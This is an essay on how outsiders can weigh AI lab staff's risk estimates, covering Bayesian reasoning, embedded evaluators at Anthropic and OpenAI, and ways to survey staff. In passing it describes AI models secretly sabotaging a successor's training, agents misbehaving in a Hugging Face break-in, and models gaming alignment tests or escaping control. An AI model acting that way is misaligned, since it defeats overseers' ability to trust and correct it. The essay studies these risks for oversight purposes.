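Hubinger has long believed the risk is serious. In 2019, years before he worked at Anthropic, he co-wrote an influential paper on how a trained system could end up with goals its designers never chose. Someone who knew this in September 2026 could have roughly guessed his risk estimate of more than 10%, so hearing it should hardly have changed their own. A change in his estimate would have been more informative. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence was also more informative than the estimate.

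The former sceptic's ratio of 3 depends on how the outsider came to hear from that person. The ratio would be right if the outsider had picked one sceptic in advance and asked again a year later. But suppose fifty sceptics used the model and only those who became worried spoke in public. Even if each had only a 10% chance of becoming worried when the risk was low, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. Hearing from a former sceptic would then be nearly certain whether the risk was high or low, so the ratio would fall to about 1. An outsider who hears from one should therefore ask how many colleagues used the same model and did not become worried.

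The reported failure in the table is a hypothetical case in which a model secretly sabotages the training of its successor. The table assumes that this would happen in 90% of high-risk worlds and 10% of low-risk ones, and that staff would always report it. It also assumes that staff would mistakenly report sabotage in 20% of cases where none happened. Because of these false reports, an unconfirmed report has a ratio of only 3.3. If outsiders then confirm the sabotage, the probability of a high-risk world rises from 15% to 32%. If they investigate thoroughly and find that it never happened, the probability falls to about 0.6%. Once they have checked, the insider's sincerity, motives and career hardly matter, because everyone else can reason from what happened.

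Outsiders have confirmed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face about as well as anyone could ask. The victim announced it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved. The incident also gave politicians something specific to ask about. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister to ask what rules covered the reporting of such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Still, the ratio for the break-in is probably well below 9, because many sceptics also expect agents to misbehave. If 60% of low-risk worlds would have produced a similar incident, the ratio is 1.5 and the outsider's 5% rises only to about 7%.

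### An insider who says the risk is negligible

Outsiders should ask the same questions about reassurance. An executive who has always called AI safe, and whose shares depend on it, might repeat this in 85% of high-risk worlds and 90% of low-risk ones. Hearing it again would lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of high risk from 5% to 4.7%. A safety researcher who had worried for years and then relaxed after studying an unreleased model would be much better evidence. If that would happen in 10% of high-risk worlds and 30% of low-risk ones, it would lower the same 5% estimate to about 1.7%. The drop would be smaller if the outsider heard from this researcher only because the company chose someone reassuring to speak.

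Many reassuring statements are about existing models, so outsiders can check them more easily than claims about superintelligence. Anthropic argued in an August 2026 risk report that the danger from its models automating AI research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can now be more confident that those models were safe enough, but they should trust Anthropic a little less to notice promptly when later models are not.

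Passing a test is usually weaker evidence than failing one. A single act of sabotage shows that a model is capable of sabotage, but a model that behaves well may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Letting outsiders look

METR's longest study at Anthropic shows what access can add to staff impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the study for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, and they held about fifteen interviews. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

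The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR concluded that models were improving only about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Both figures could be right, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may teach researchers nothing. But an outsider who took the employees' sincere answer as a measure of AI progress would have overestimated it about sixfold, going by METR's estimate.

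METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what it believed privately. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company reportedly considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it conveyed much less doubt than the company had.

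However, much of the evidence behind METR's own conclusion is secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A company's methods for making faster progress are among its most valuable secrets, so the best-informed assessments may also be the hardest for anyone else to check.

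Both leading companies have since agreed to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months.

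The rules about publishing differ in ways that matter to a reader:

| Arrangement | What the company can remove, or ask to remove | What the evaluators can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's August to October study of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether a finding depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | What kind of information it was, and whether they think removing it was justified |
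| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not just because the finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

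Anthropic has given up any right to veto METR's publications. At OpenAI, the ban on publishing results about internal models could hide the most important findings, since outsiders know least about the newest models. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the executives will read it, but the public won't.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. Under another of Apollo's conditions, which he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused. The rule protects readers from office gossip, but if twenty frightened researchers confide in Apollo's team, the public may never find out.

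### What embedded evaluators can verify

An evaluator needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building every assessment around such claims. Apollo will assess four of them at OpenAI, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. Access during development matters because a finished model may reveal little about what went wrong earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before that stage.

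Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning to audit claims that don't exist yet. She writes that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may even score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game such tests. If she is right, even an honest evaluator with complete access might have to report an educated guess.

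So these arrangements work best for testing beliefs that insiders are already well placed to hold, about how capable the newest models are and how well current safeguards work. No evaluator can inspect a superintelligence or measure the probability that AI will kill everyone.

Outsiders also have to consider how independent the evaluators are. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with ties like these. METR's staff may therefore share some of the labs' mistakes, especially about what a superintelligence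 would do. The ties are less of a problem when METR measures benchmark scores, and METR did contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but the consultancy Accenture does. When Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that concession. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed this for some factories by having a central fund pay randomly assigned auditors a fixed fee and having other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it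 can't show how much of the improvement came from the funding alone.

Companies can also decide which outsiders see their models and evidence. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted METR study. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's UK head, White (2026), told the committee that the missing details could help other developers go faster, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in a reply under the same title. Giving the committee a copy would be an improvement even if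 the public never saw the evidence, because a second group with no stake in METR's reputation could say whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### What lab leaders can do with their own staff's beliefs

A chief executive deciding how worried to be faces a milder version of the outsider's problem. The company employs thousands of informed people, but their opinions are correlated, and some will say what they think the boss wants to hear. Several inexpensive methods can help.

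The simplest method is to collect written estimates before a meeting starts. People's answers tend to converge once they see each other's, as the Zurich students' did, so a leader who hears only the discussion misses their original disagreement. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps that disagreement. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator shows them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better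 than other structured methods.

The main limitation of the Delphi method is that experts can converge without anyone knowing whether they are right. In an early RAND exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody has ever learned the right number, and extinction estimates have the same problem. If all the experts learned from the same essays, the method will bring their answers closer together without correcting the mistakes they share. Many of the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed also used students answering factual questions, a very different task from asking engineers about superintelligence.

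Anonymous polls can show whether worry varies by team and length of service, but they need more care than an emoji poll on Slack. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that an internal staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the staff's poor calibration. Splitting answers by team also makes people easier to identify, so a lab should not report on groups of fewer than about ten. AIWI, which is running the outside survey of lab employees mentioned earlier, tells people to use their own devices and lets them skip any question. It can't check their identities directly, so it asks trivia questions that only someone inside a lab should be able to answer. A lab could let an outside organisation issue single-use codes to staff, which would keep out impostors without letting managers see who wrote what.

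If staff don't trust any of this, they can use randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 out of 100 people say yes to "I think we should delay this release", about 50 of them said yes because they got heads. The other 10 came from the 50 or so people who got tails, so about 20% of staff want a delay. Managers can't tell who they are. The results are noisier than those of a direct survey, so the technique suits a whole company better than a team of twelve.

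Lab leaders can find out whose judgement to trust by scoring people's forecasts about the next few months. A lab might ask every quarter whether an agent will get unauthorised internet access, or whether a new safeguard will survive a month of attacks. The Brier score for each answer is the squared gap between the probability and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gave 20% to an event that happened scores 0.64, and someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04. Practice and teaching seem to help. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training made participants in a four-year geopolitical tournament 6 to 11% more accurate. A good score on these questions is a reason to consult someone about the next release, but not to adopt their p(doom).

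People who leave may be franker than people who stay, but perhaps only some time after they leave. In a 1985 study, Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons employees gave when they left with the reasons they gave 18 months later. The share blaming pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share blaming their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%. A lab that wants to know whether people leave because they fear its technology should have an outsider interview them when they leave and again a year or so later, when they no longer need a reference. It should also make sure that nothing they say can affect their shares.

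Leaders can appoint someone to argue against a planned release, and should first look for an employee who already has doubts. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted a group to produce more and better ideas than a person playing devil's advocate. Asking the plan's supporters to criticise it themselves may work even better. In a later experiment with the motorcycle lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague told bargainers to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

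Finally, a lab can have people who own none of its shares decide whether its models are safe. Anthropic already says that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder and presumably owns a large stake. A lab could give the final decision to a small panel on fixed salaries, or at least require the panel's agreement. Panel members would still face other pressures, such as loyalty to colleagues and the wish to be part of something important. But a financial stake is the easiest pressure to remove, and removing it would make the panel's reassurance more believable.

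### Acting on a discounted 10%

An outsider who gives lab staff's beliefs no weight still has their own prior, which may be well above zero. The outsider in the first example had a p(doom) of about 3.5% before listening to anyone at a lab.

Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but much smaller risks would also be unacceptable. If an outsider cuts Hubinger's figure tenfold, to 1% over a decade, the risk is still about 1 in 1,000 a year. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core, which need not kill anyone, is 1 in 10,000 a year. Britain's safety regulator treats an industrial accident that would kill fifty people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Aviation rules aim to keep each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner below about one in a billion per hour of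 flight. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, averaged over the hours in a year, is over a hundred times that. Even a hundredfold discount to Hubinger's figure would only bring the risk of everyone dying down to 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the benchmark for reactor core damage.

Engineers can support those limits with test data and accident records, whereas the 1% comes from dividing a guess by ten. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such numbers. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem, which he called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but if he decides by multiplying the probability of the reward by its size, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good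 bet.

The mugging argument works best against probabilities so small that nobody would normally plan for them. A 1% risk over a decade isn't that small, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. The complaint that a risk estimate has no solid foundation is harder to answer, but it applies equally to an estimate of zero. A government that does nothing because the evidence is poor is acting as if the risk were negligible, and has no better data for that than Hubinger has for 10%.

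How much this justifies depends on the measure. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without it, r is the fraction of that chance it removes, L is the loss and C is what the precaution costs. With p at 0.1% and eight billion lives at stake, a measure that removed just 1% of the risk would save 80,000 lives on average. But r can be negative. If a rule held back careful companies and let careless ones catch up, and so raised the risk by 1%, it would cost 80,000 lives instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, so a smaller p isn't their only reason for opposing it.

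Mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and access for evaluators cost little and are unlikely to make a catastrophe more probable. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence of how AI fails. These measures are easy to justify if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and probably even if it is 0.1%. An international halt to frontier development could do far more harm, including delaying medical treatments by years. Someone deciding whether to support a halt needs to know whether every major developer would stop, and an AI researcher's p(doom), however sincere, doesn't help them judge that.
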